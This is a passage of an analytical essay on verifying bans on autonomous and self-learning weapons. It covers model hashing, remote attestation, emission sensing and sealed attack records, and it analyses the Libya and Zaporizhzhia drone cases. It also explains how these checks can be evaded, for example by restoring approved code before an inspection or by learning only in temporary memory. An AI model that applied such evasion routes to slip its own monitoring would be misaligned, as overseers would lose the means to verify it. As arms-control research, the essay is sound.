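The simplest inspection is to open the machine and look at its processors. Chips for running AI models do many calculations in parallel, use less precise numbers and keep memory close to the processor. If the subsystem that releases the weapon has no such chip, and no connection to one elsewhere, AI probably doesn't control it. The inspection reveals little about the owner's software, since an inspector can't read a program by looking at a circuit board.

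The check fails because ordinary processors can also run AI, only more slowly. Mittelsteadt concedes that they may be enough for a small drone, though he expects large, expensive systems to need the faster chips. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) thinks that a missing AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. That seems overstated, since the Harpy needs only simple tracking to attack radars. Kallenborn says that finding a chip is not conclusive either, because a drone may use one to process images or guide its final approach while a person still selects the target. He also suggests looking for a way of receiving commands, which is useful because a drone without one is very likely autonomous, although a state that expected inspectors could fit a cheap radio.

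Learning adds no conspicuous hardware, so an inspector could not rely on a large computer or a heavy battery to recognise a weapon that learns. In *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors*, Cereda, Rusci and colleagues (2024) had drones weighing less than 50 grams adjust their own neural networks during the first part of a mission. The adjustment took 22 seconds and reduced the error on a visual task by up to 30 per cent. In *Training on the Fly* (2024), on-board learning took about half a second and used one megabyte of memory and 19 milliwatts of power. The drones used self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data themselves, because nobody on the ground supplied correct answers. These were research drones, and their task was much easier than telling an army lorry from a civilian one.

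### Tracing the order to fire

Mittelsteadt's most original proposal is to inspect only part of the machine. A drone has subsystems for navigation, communications, fuel, targeting and so on. The owner would open some of them to inspectors, as "verification zones", and keep the others closed, as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI.

The inspector then traces where instructions come from. If the rule requires a human decision to fire, the weapon-release subsystem must be open. The drone complies with the rule if that subsystem takes orders only from another open subsystem that passes on a person's command, whatever the closed zones contain. If an order to fire can arrive from a closed zone, the inspector can't rule out that AI sent it. The owner can separate the zones physically, by leaving out the wiring between them, or with a short program called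 a checkpoint, which lets only certain instructions through. A checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject an order to fire from it.

This means the inspector may have to read only one short program instead of all the drone's software. However, manufacturers would have to redesign their weapons, because subsystems in existing ones are often too entangled to separate. Sending every instruction through one point may also slow the weapon down, and opening code to inspectors creates a risk that hackers will exploit it.

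A checkpoint also has to distinguish a person's order from an imitation, because software in a closed zone could copy the format of a radio command. A digital signature would help if its secret key stayed at the control station, but the owner could copy the key onto the weapon. The method therefore works better against accidental or unauthorised control by AI than against a government determined to cheat.

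The same approach could help check the machine-learning clause discussed earlier. The inspector would ask what can write to the memory that holds the mission parameters, rather than what can order the weapon to fire. If the learning component has no path to the permitted area or the time limit, it can't change them. The most secure option is memory that nothing on board can rewrite. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, call this a naive defence for ordinary devices because it also prevents legitimate updates. An army might accept this for a few limits that change only between missions, if technicians could replace the memory chip. The limit on target types would still depend on the recognition model.

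Networks make inspection harder, because a drone with no AI on board could pass every check in the depot and still rely on a distant server to identify its targets. If the September 2026 definition is as broad as Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!, an inspector might have to follow the drone's connections to radar stations and data centres, which few governments would allow.

### Hashing approved code

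A cryptographic hash can reveal later changes to a file. It is a short code that a computer calculates from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, a changed file produces a different one for all practical purposes, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. SHA-256 hashes are always 64 characters long, including the one Mittelsteadt calculated from the whole Book of Genesis.

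Inspectors would approve a weapon's code, hash it and keep the hash. On a later visit they would hash the code again and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the code has not changed, and the inspectors would not need to keep a copy of it. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the weapon that periodically calculates the hash and broadcasts it, so that observers don't have to wait for the next visit.

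He considers whether someone might find two programs with the same hash, and rightly dismisses this as immensely improbable for the best functions. Other limits matter more. A hash can show that a program hasn't changed, but not that the program was legal to begin with. It also doesn't hide the contents of a file that has only a few possible versions. If a list of mission parameters could take only a thousand forms, an opponent could hash all thousand and see which one matched, so the owner would need to add secret random data to the file before hashing it.

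### What learning does to the hash

Suppose a drone's recognition model has five million settings and the computer stores each in four bytes. The file is then 20 megabytes long. Write θ for the settings and *H* for the hash function. Before the mission the inspector records

$$h_0 = H(\theta_{\text{before}})$$

and after the mission checks whether

$$H(\theta_{\text{after}}) = h_0$$

A frozen model's settings do not change during a flight, so the hashes taken before and after will match, however long the drone flew and whatever its sensors recorded.

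Suppose the drone then learns, and one update changes a single setting from 1.0 to 1.1, as happened to the gun in the earlier example. In the usual four-byte format, the computer stores 1.0 as 3F800000 and 1.1 as 3F8CCCCD. The other 4,999,999 settings stay the same, but the new hash looks nothing like the old one. The inspector can tell from the hash that the file has changed, but not whether the change was large or small, harmless or dangerous.

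This makes a rule of "no learning in the field" easier to check than a rule that allows learning within limits. If a thousand drones start with the same model, then under the stricter rule each should still have the original hash when it returns, and the inspector only has to compare a thousand hashes with the original. If the rule allows some learning, the hashes of drones that have lawfully learned no longer match, and each drone may now have a different model. The inspector would have to test every model to find out what it had learned. With 10,000 test scenes, the inspector would have to check ten million decisions, then look more closely at those that had changed. The owner would also have to let the inspector run the models, which reveals much more than a hash does.

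The stricter rule would also forbid harmless improvements, such as learning to fly in a crosswind, if they changed a file the rule covers. States could limit the rule to targeting models, but they would then have to make sure that nothing outside those models' files affected targeting.

This reasoning is based on how hashes work, not on a trial with weapons. It also assumes that the inspector can read the memory and knows which file the weapon actually ran.

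### Reading the memory

In *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*, More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho (2026) tried to copy the built-in software of three cheap drones made by Holy Stone. They attached clips to the memory chips, copied the contents several times and hashed each copy with SHA-256. For each of two models, all successful copies had the same hash. About half of the attempts succeeded with alligator clips, and about three-quarters with small hooks that gripped each pin separately. Copies from the third model were also the right size, but their hashes differed between attempts, and only one contained a recognisable block of compressed data.

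Nobody had changed the software on the third drone between readings. If its hash had been evidence under a treaty, a bad reading could have looked like a breach. A match is more informative than a mismatch because a faulty reading is extremely unlikely to produce the right hash by chance. Inspectors who found a mismatch would need to repeat the reading until it was stable before accusing anyone. They would also need to hash the model separately from flight logs and other data that change on every flight.

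Military drones will probably be harder to read than the Holy Stone drone, whose software had no special protection. Kallenborn expects sophisticated military drones to have encryption and perhaps functions that destroy the drone before an investigator can examine it. Manufacturers can also lock the ports that engineers use for testing, or set the chips in resin. In an agreed inspection, the owner could remove these protections, but the inspector would still need some assurance that the owner's equipment was reading the real memory and not playing back an approved copy.

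### Knowing which file ran

Engineers have worked on part of this problem through remote attestation. In the version that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe, a trusted checker sends the device a number it has never used before. The device calculates a code from that number, the contents of its program memory and a secret key, then sends the code back. The checker compares it with the code that the approved program should produce. Because the number is new each time, the device cannot reuse an old answer. Special hardware or permanent memory protects the key.

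A matching hash shows only which model the weapon held when it was checked. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes software that infects a device, does its damage and erases itself before the next check, which then finds nothing wrong. TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use". A weapon could similarly load a forbidden model for an attack and restore the approved one before the next check, so its hash would match both times.

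The proposed remedy is a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed and includes that time in every answer to the checker. If the last change is later than the last authorised update, someone has interfered. On a simple processor with eight kilobytes of program memory, the check took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a second for the older method, because the device no longer had to go through its whole memory each time. Such a record would be very useful for enforcing a ban on learning in the field if it also covered the model, because the inspector would only have to confirm that the last change came before take-off.

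Comparing hashes would still miss some learning. A device usually stores its program in permanent memory but keeps the data it is working on in temporary memory, which empties when the power goes off. A drone could copy its model into temporary memory, update that copy throughout the mission and lose the changes on landing. The permanent file would be unchanged, so its hash would match. To exclude this, somebody would have to read the drone's program at least once to confirm that it contains no routine for learning, and the inspector would then have to hash the program along with the model.

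De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also describe a method for proving that a particular piece of code ran and produced a particular result, which is closer to what an inspector wants. But it is designed for very simple chips with kilobytes of memory, too little for a 20-megabyte recognition model. More seriously, their security analysis leaves out attackers who physically alter the hardware, which is reasonable for a factory sensor that a hacker attacks from a distance. Under a weapons treaty, however, the likely cheat is the government that owns the drone, employs the engineers and can replace any chip.

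### Anti-tamper measures

The same difficulty affects anti-tamper technology more generally. The US Department of Defense uses the term for techniques that make altering or exploiting software so slow and expensive that the product is obsolete before anyone succeeds. Hashing can be one of these techniques. Mittelsteadt's other main example is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but people can't understand it. Inspectors could keep a copy of the scrambled program and compare it with what they found on the next visit. This would reveal any change, including one the weapon had made by learning.

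Mittelsteadt acknowledges two weaknesses of obfuscation. The US military research agency DARPA estimated that the best techniques of the time took only about a day to crack, and even a scrambled program can reveal what a weapon can do and where it is vulnerable. A third weakness is that the owner has the original program and can alter it and scramble it again. Inspectors would notice the change at the next comparison, but they could also have detected it with a hash, which wouldn't require giving them a working copy of the program.

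### Listening to the electronics

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals as they work, known as Van Eck radiation, which spies have long tried to use to eavesdrop. Mittelsteadt proposes fixing a sensor to an approved weapon to record the patterns that its normal software produces and raise an alarm if a new one appears. This is perhaps the closest thing to a neutron detector for software, because it measures a physical effect and the inspector need not read any code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

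This would be much harder on a battlefield, where radar, jamming and power lines interfere with the signals. The patterns also drift as circuits age. Even a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about ten of every thousand legal drones. Mittelsteadt also warns that a model that changes itself may alter the emissions, which researchers would have to study.

The method might be better at detecting learning as it happens than at detecting the changes afterward. A recognition model does the same multiplications and additions before and after an update, only with different numbers, so the pattern may hardly change. But during learning, the processor also has to calculate errors and adjust the settings, which it never does for a frozen model. A sensor might pick that up even if the drone kept the changes only in temporary memory, where a hash would miss them. Nobody should rely on this without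 trials on real drones, and an army may not want a foreign sensor on its aircraft monitoring the electronics.

### Building the check into the chip

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, go further and consider a secure processor that supervises an AI chip and produces trustworthy reports on what the chip has done or will do. They designed it mainly for data centres and call its extension to military drones quite speculative. If the processor only reported on the drone, a government could stop the reports at any time and break its promise, although other governments could respond in kind. A processor that could also block forbidden operations might, for instance, prevent any change to the targeting model during a mission, which would come close to the December draft's requirement that a weapon "cannot" change its mission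 parameters by itself.

Aarne and Petrie do not answer the hardest questions: how to translate the treaty into rules that a chip can check, how to prevent the owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out, and how other states could confirm that the swap is impossible without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

Their discussion of chip factories does offer something that inspectors could use with any of these methods. They need not examine every item. If they pick a random fraction *p* of the stock and the owner has altered *n* items, the chance of picking at least one altered item is approximately

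$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If inspectors check one drone in a hundred and 300 have been altered, the chance of finding at least one altered drone is about 95 per cent. If only ten have been altered, the chance is less than 10 per cent, but missing a breach that small is acceptable under Nitze's standard. These figures hold only if inspectors recognise an altered drone when they pick one. If the owner restored the approved software on all 300 the night before the inspection, even checking every drone in the depot would not help.

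### Secrecy

The clearest recent objection to opening up software came from Türkiye. A few hours before the expert group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate spoke at the United Nations session against any duty to share source code, training data or proprietary technologies. She added that the report should not affect states' legitimate research, development and industrial activities. This is one government's reading of a report that creates no inspections, but a proposal for software inspections would face the same objection in a forum that decides by consensus.

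The objection has merit, even if it also serves as an excuse. Nicholas Marsh of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quoted by FlightGlobal, argues that it is difficult or impossible to share a weapon's code without revealing its technical specifications. Lueck describes experiments in which researchers made recognition systems misidentify images or objects by changing them slightly. In one, the system could mistake a picture of a washing machine for a safe. An enemy with a copy of a drone's learned model could look for paint patterns that hide a tank from it. Training data might also reveal which vehicles an army had managed to film, and where.

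*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that inspectors could verify nuclear treaties without seeing much of the valuable research behind the missiles and bombers. A ban on learning in the field could have some of the same advantage. An inspector can check that a model hasn't changed by comparing two hashes, without seeing source code or training data, so Türkiye's words would not rule out that check. But the objection does apply to checking whether the program can learn in temporary memory, because the inspector would have to read the program. Mittelsteadt's zones might limit the reading to a small part of the software, and he expects states to keep their most secret technology out of any part they have agreed to open. But a state would first have to design its weapon so that the part inspectors need to read contains few secrets, and armies are most likely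 to have secrets in their targeting software.

### Banning what inspectors can see

States could avoid the software problem by banning all armed vehicles without a crew, whether a person or a computer controls them. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that such a ban would be straightforward to verify. Most of these vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily distinguish them from piloted ones. Altmann adds that weapons need visible fittings, such as bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points under the wings. Inspectors could check that uncrewed aircraft lacked them, and could watch military exercises, as European states did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The ban would apply whether or not a vehicle's software could learn.

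Altmann considers this the best solution for verification and international security, but thinks it is too late. In 2024 he counted around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft and about 30 making or developing them. Kallenborn reported a year later that Ukraine and Russia had each built and fielded more than a million drones. Neither is likely to give up weapons its defence depends on, and Ukraine would have to give up remotely piloted drones that most campaigners don't want to ban. The visible signs are also less reliable for small drones than for large ones. A hobby quadcopter that carries a camera can be quickly armed by taping a grenade underneath, and it needs no bomb bay.

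In 2024, Altmann thought a ban on autonomous weapons alone was still possible because armies did not yet depend on them. Reports of autonomous drones over Ukraine now weaken that argument, though many armies still have little to give up. Violations of such a ban would leave some evidence outside the weapon itself, because large test programmes are hard to hide and Gubrud and Altmann expect effective autonomous weapons to need extensive testing in autonomous mode. Observers might still be unable to tell whether people were flying the drones. Kallenborn also warns that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that choose their own targets. Watching test ranges is therefore more likely to expose a large and sophisticated force than a crude one.

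Altmann considers it practically impossible to confirm that an individual weapon complies with a ban before it is used. Altmann would instead have armies keep secure records of each attack for inspectors to examine later.

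## Checking after an attack whether a human was in control

Altmann's idea of secure attack records goes back to his 2013 paper with Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University. It requires a weapon's owner to prove that a person ordered each attack, so inspectors don't have to prove that the weapon's software contains no autonomous option. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that checking for human control in each use of force may well be possible. Inspectors might still miss a hidden autonomous mode in a weapon at a depot, but any attack that used it would lack a human order.

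The scheme needs a suitable rule to enforce. Altmann proposes that a treaty require a responsible and accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, except in automatic close-in defence. This rule is much stricter than the clauses under discussion in Geneva, which would let a weapon attack by itself within limits people set.

### Recording and sealing an attack

Suppose an operator presses a button at 14:03:22.0 to order a drone to fire a missile at a lorry. Under the scheme, the following happens.

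1. *The console records the decision.* The recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to fire. It contains the video and other data on the operator's screen, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. In the 2013 version, the two people carry their identity codes in physical keys, and the weapon does not work without them.
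2. *The drone records the shot.* A recorder on board notes that the missile left at 14:03:22.4 and keeps the data that the weapon generated.
3. *Software seals both recordings.* It calculates a hash of each one and stores the hash with its time stamp in a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software inspectors know in full. The recordings themselves stay in the army's own "black boxes". Gubrud and Altmann call the console's hash and time stamp a "use of force identifier".
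4. *The console sends its identifier to the drone.* This happens immediately after the shot, and the drone's glass box stores the identifier too.
5. *Inspectors collect the hashes.* They visit periodically, check that the glass boxes work and download the contents. Alternatively, the consoles pass their hashes to a national server, which the treaty body reads over a secure channel.
6. *The treaty body asks for some of the originals.* It does so months later, though probably not much more than a year, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting. It hashes each recording again. If the result matches the stored hash, nobody has altered the recording since the attack, and the examiners can watch what the operator did.

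The button press at 22.0 seconds comes before the launch at 22.4, as it must if the order caused the shot. This check works only if the two clocks agree. If the drone's clock ran half a second slow, it would record the launch at 21.9 seconds, and a lawful shot would appear to precede the order. The treaty could allow a tolerance of one second, but then a weapon could fire by itself, receive a human order just afterwards, and still pass the check.

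Altmann treats the identifier in the drone's glass box as proof that the console and the drone were in contact at the time of the attack. The console sends the identifier just after the shot, so strictly it proves only that they were in contact then. That is good enough for most purposes, because a link that worked just after the shot probably also worked just before it.

Altmann rules out live monitoring because it would get in the way of operations and might let the enemy intercept useful information. Checking after a delay avoids these problems. Gubrud and Altmann add that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would be readable and would show when and how often an army attacked.

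Gubrud and Altmann also want a state to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack. A single hash does not allow this, because anyone checking it needs the whole recording. The software would have to hash the screen video, the view of the hands, the commands and the identities separately, so that the state could, for example, hand over the commands without showing how sharp its cameras are. This is a standard technique and would not be hard to add.

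Altmann expects the scheme to pose little technical difficulty and have negligible cost, since armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. This argument is more convincing for large drones with permanent control stations than for the cheap ones that Russia and Ukraine build by the hundred thousand. He acknowledges that the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. In the meantime, states could try it voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary keeping the hashes.

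### When the weapon destroys itself

Many small attack drones explode when they hit the target, destroying the glass box on board. Altmann proposes a different procedure for these drones, in which the drone sends its data to the control station immediately before the attack and the station calculates and stores both hashes. He notes that the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out.

The variant is weaker because both hashes come from the control station. In the main scheme, a cheat would have to falsify one record at the console and a matching one inside a sealed box on the drone. In the variant, whoever controls the station can supply invented drone data before the software hashes it, and the hash would still match that data when checked.

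The station's record may also stop too early. Suppose an operator marks a lorry from two kilometres away, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 300 metres from the lorry. If the drone continues towards the lorry, the attack complies with the rule. If it switches to a nearby bus, the software has chosen the target. The record would be the same in both cases because it ends when the link is cut, so examiners would need other evidence of what the drone hit.

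### Auditing the records

The treaty body could not watch every recording from a major war. Gubrud and Altmann originally wanted it to request a recording only when there was evidence of illegal autonomous operation. A year later, Gubrud suggested that the body might also have a quota of random inspections, and Altmann's 2024 version allows both.

The calculation for random inspections is similar to the one for picking drones at random from a depot. If *f* is the share of recorded attacks that broke the rule and examiners check *n* recordings, all of them are lawful with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one breach is

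$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 2 per cent of attacks broke the rule and examiners check 100 recordings, *P*, the chance of finding at least one violation, is about 87 per cent. Checking 149 raises it to 95 per cent. The total number of attacks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 149 recordings would be enough for ten thousand attacks or a million.

Rare breaches are much harder to find. If one attack in a thousand broke the rule, examiners who checked 100 recordings would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach, and they would need to check about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If they found nothing wrong in 100 recordings, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the share of breaches was below about 3 per cent. For an army that made 10,000 attacks, that could still mean nearly 300 breaches.

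As with the drones, examiners have to recognise a breach when it appears in a recording. If they can recognise only half of the breaches, the effective value of *f* falls from 2 to 1 per cent, and the chance of recognising at least one breach in 100 recordings falls from 87 to 63 per cent.

A worse problem is that examiners cannot sample an attack that was never recorded. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, 200 of them autonomous, and uses drones without glass boxes for those 200. The treaty body receives 9,800 hashes, all from lawful attacks, so the chance of finding a violation is zero even if examiners check every recording. A government that deliberately breaks the rule is likely to do this. Random audits are better at catching a careless unit that leaves the equipment running.

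Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. Inspectors could then compare the register with the drones still in stock, the recorded attacks and the declared losses, and ask about any registered drone missing from all three. This would work for a fleet of fifty large aircraft but badly for small drones, because jamming and gunfire bring down so many that an army could easily declare 200 lost. The register would also omit drones that the state built in secret.

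Inspectors can partly solve this problem by starting from a list of attacks that the suspected state does not control. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of a breach. If a village reports an explosion at a certain time and place, the treaty body can ask the state for the recording of that attack. A state that cannot produce one would have to explain why. But first someone has to show that the explosion came from that state's drone, which usually means examining the wreckage.

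### Evidence from the battlefield

Kallenborn relies on such evidence and does not depend on the suspected state to keep records. He would look at how weapons behave in combat, and then at whatever the losing side or investigators can recover afterwards. His essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, an article he wrote with Marcel Plichta.

The first indicator is reaction speed. A remote operator has to wait for the signal, understand the picture and decide, which may take from a few seconds to some minutes. If a tank comes out of a wood and a drone dives at it a third of a second later, no remote operator made that choice. To establish this, observers would need sensor recordings of both the tank's appearance and the start of the dive. They would also have to rule out that the operator had marked the tank before it entered the wood and the software was only following it. A slow reaction doesn't prove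 that a human was in control, since a programmer can add a five-second pause, though this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

Another indicator is the number of drones per operator. An operator can't steer hundreds of drones at once, so a very large coordinated attack suggests that computers are doing some of the steering. Altmann similarly describes a swarm that splits into so many independent groups that the army would need an unrealistic number of operators. Kallenborn points out that an army could get much the same effect by programming each drone to follow a fixed satellite-navigation route, which few people want to ban. He would therefore look for drones that adapt to events during the attack.

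The number of drones per operator is becoming a less useful indicator as armies automate flying separately from targeting. In May 2026, at a Turkish military exercise, one operator launched 20 Kargu drones that flew to the area by themselves and struck targets with live warheads, according to their manufacturer, STM (2026). An observer who counted 20 drones and one operator would rightly conclude that the swarm was highly automated, but could not tell from the count whether the operator had chosen the targets.

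Wreckage can provide more direct evidence. Recovered drones may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the components of captured weapons. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, so they need no antenna and give off no radio signal. Investigators would have to rule out such a fibre before treating a missing radio receiver as a sign of autonomy, which is how Kallenborn interprets it.

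Kallenborn does not expect forensics to settle every case, partly because of the encryption and self-destruct functions mentioned earlier. Investigators often have reference copies of the software and lists of known parts for common commercial drones, but they lack these for military models. He would supplement evidence from the wreckage with intercepted orders and with what a government publishes about its doctrine and training. This additional evidence can make an accusation more plausible, but it seldom shows what happened in a particular attack. He therefore aims only to deter the most egregious uses and strengthen international norms, and does not expect to stop autonomous weapons altogether.

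### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known accusation so far concerns an earlier model of the same Turkish drone. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on that country, described an offensive that forces of the Tripoli government began in March 2020 with Turkish support. It said that supply convoys and retreating soldiers of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar were attacked by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

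The panel's passage describes how someone had programmed the weapons, and the "or" leaves open which kind of drone made any particular attack. It gives no date, place or victim for an attack without an operator. Many news outlets went further and took the passage to mean that a robot had hunted people down by itself for the first time. The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own, but a general note for that part of the report lists confidential military sources, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, among other sources.

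It isn't clear that such an attack killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted. James Vincent reached the same conclusion in a Verge article, which Rešlová reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students. Vincent did read the panel's phrase "suffered significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's forces, but in the original it follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those.

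Ismail Demir, then head of Türkiye's defence industry agency, denied the accusation. He said that the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engaged a target they could not fully identify. But he also said, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, as the EurAsian Times reported. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) cites anonymous Turkish military sources who confirmed that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times, and said that it flew autonomously to the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike.

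Specialists read the same paragraph differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning had selected targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He also pointed out that the battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

The dispute was never settled, mainly because the same physical evidence would fit both accounts. The Kargu-2 has a manual and an autonomous mode, so one recovered with a working radio and a recognition model on board could have been operating in either. A witness on the ground could not have told which mode it was in. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), doubts that more technical detail would have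 helped much, because people also disagree about what counts as autonomous. If the drones only locked on to moving objects in their video, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile than to what most people call a killer robot.

Console recordings could have settled whether an operator ordered each strike, but inspectors probably could not have obtained them. The panel found that Türkiye had violated the arms embargo by transferring the Kargu-2 to Libya, and a state that supplies weapons in breach of an embargo is unlikely to register them with an international body first.

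### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that the drone had chosen its final target without an operator.

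Several of Kallenborn's indicators were present. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage. Encryption did not hinder them, and some of the drones had failed to explode. One module contained terrain images, which would help the drone stay on course, and code indicating what kinds of object it could recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed the module's identity from photographs.

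These findings support one another much better than any published about Libya. The minicomputer alone would prove little, but together with the missing antennas, the radio silence and the readable code, it makes it unlikely that a person chose the final target. The main weakness is that all the physical evidence came from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones from the attack, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a search for optical fibre. A fibre-optic cable would also explain the lack of antennas and radio signals, though not the code for choosing targets.

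According to the investigators, operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station, and on its final approach it looked for propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. It failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. The drone chose the tank, so Ruberry (2026) had good reason for the title *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. But if the law forbade an attack on that petrol station, the first fault was in the order a person gave, and proof of human control would not have excused it.

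Future investigations may be harder than this one, because a state that expects the enemy to capture its drones can encrypt the next batch and fit an unused antenna. Ukraine has been testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets themselves, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Both sides now have reason to hide from each other how their drones work.

### Whether the operator exercised judgement

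Even complete and genuine recordings would not fully settle whether a human was in control. They could show that the console was in contact with the weapon and that someone pressed the button before it fired, but Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that the command came from a particular person. An officer could lend someone a key, and a camera that films only the operator's hands would not identify the operator.

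Proving that the person exercised judgement is even harder. Gubrud and Altmann criticise the American definition of selecting a target because it does not specify what an operator must do. They ask whether the operator can simply say "Go" if the screen shows only one group of possible targets. They would require an unmistakable action to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. They would also require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and to hold fire otherwise.

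STM's tests show how little a button press can reveal about human control. According to STM, a Kargu swarm in a live test near Ankara divided itself into groups for three targets, and the groups then attacked together "upon a single operator command". Güleryüz described the larger demonstration in May as the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". Yet STM's product page, *KARGU*, states that the operator fully performs the precision strike under the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". The page may describe an ordinary strike by a single drone. If it also covers the swarm, STM is counting one button press as human control over 20 warheads. A recording would show the press and its exact time, but lawyers would still have to decide whether it was enough control.

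The screen video is more useful than the record of the button press because it shows what the operator could have known. If the picture was a grey smudge inside a box marked "tank", the operator had no basis for a decision except the software's label. Examiners could also compare many recordings. An operator who approved all 60 suggestions, at ten seconds each, was probably not assessing them carefully. But no minimum time guarantees judgement, because ten seconds may be enough to assess a tank in an empty field, while ten minutes may be too little for a bus that was carrying soldiers an hour ago.

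Screen recordings can more easily show that an operator failed to exercise judgement than that the operator exercised it. They also omit anything the software did not display. If a recognition model searched a street and showed the operator only the three vehicles it classified as military, the recording would not show the ambulance parked beside them. To judge whether the operator had an accurate view of the street, examiners would need the drone's raw camera images as well as the screen video.

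### Whether the model had learned

The records Gubrud and Altmann designed to prove human control contain nothing about the state of the weapon's model. If a drone suggests a lorry as a target and the operator approves it, the recorded screen, operator's hands, command and time stamps would be the same whether the suggestion came from the approved model or from one that had changed itself during the flight.

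The most important addition would be a hash of the targeting model and its program at the moment the drone selects the target. The drone would store it with the time stamp, and examiners would compare it with the hash from the last approval. If the hashes match, the model had not learned since approval, provided the drone hashed the copy it was actually using. This needs the trusted hardware described earlier, because otherwise the owner could program the drone to report the approved hash every time.

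Enforcing a rule like paragraph 36(d) of the expert group's report, which depends on whether a human executed or authorised a material change, would also require the weapon to log every change to its mission parameters, including who approved it and when. The log would not settle whether approval before launch can cover everything a weapon later learns, but it would at least show that a commander had given such approval, which is hard to establish otherwise.

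If the rule permits some learning, examiners who found a mismatch would also need the changed model and the camera images from the attack. They could run both the approved and changed versions on those images. If only the changed version picked the lorry, learning added that target, and examiners could ask whether anyone had authorised the addition. If both versions picked it, the target did not come from learning. The owner could run this test in front of inspectors without giving them a copy of either model.

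A drone that explodes has to send out its model before it is destroyed, and it may not have time. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes, so even a poor radio link can send it in an instant. The 20-megabyte model in the earlier example would take 160 seconds over a link that carries one megabit per second, and jamming may leave much less time. If only a few settings had changed, the drone could send just those. If it sent neither the model nor the changes, the treaty body would have only the hash of a destroyed model, and could tell that the drone had learned something but not what it had learned.

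## National prohibitions and legal reviews of weapons that change

A government can order its engineers to hand over the model its drones use, make its officers give evidence, and refuse to pay a supplier that keeps secrets. It therefore avoids most of the obstacles that would stop a foreign inspector, such as having to work out from a hash what the drones have learned. The weakness of national rules is that the government is usually checking its own compliance.

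### The duty to review new weapons

The main international rule on legal reviews of weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not, although the US armed forces began reviewing their weapons before the protocol existed and still do so under a Pentagon directive.

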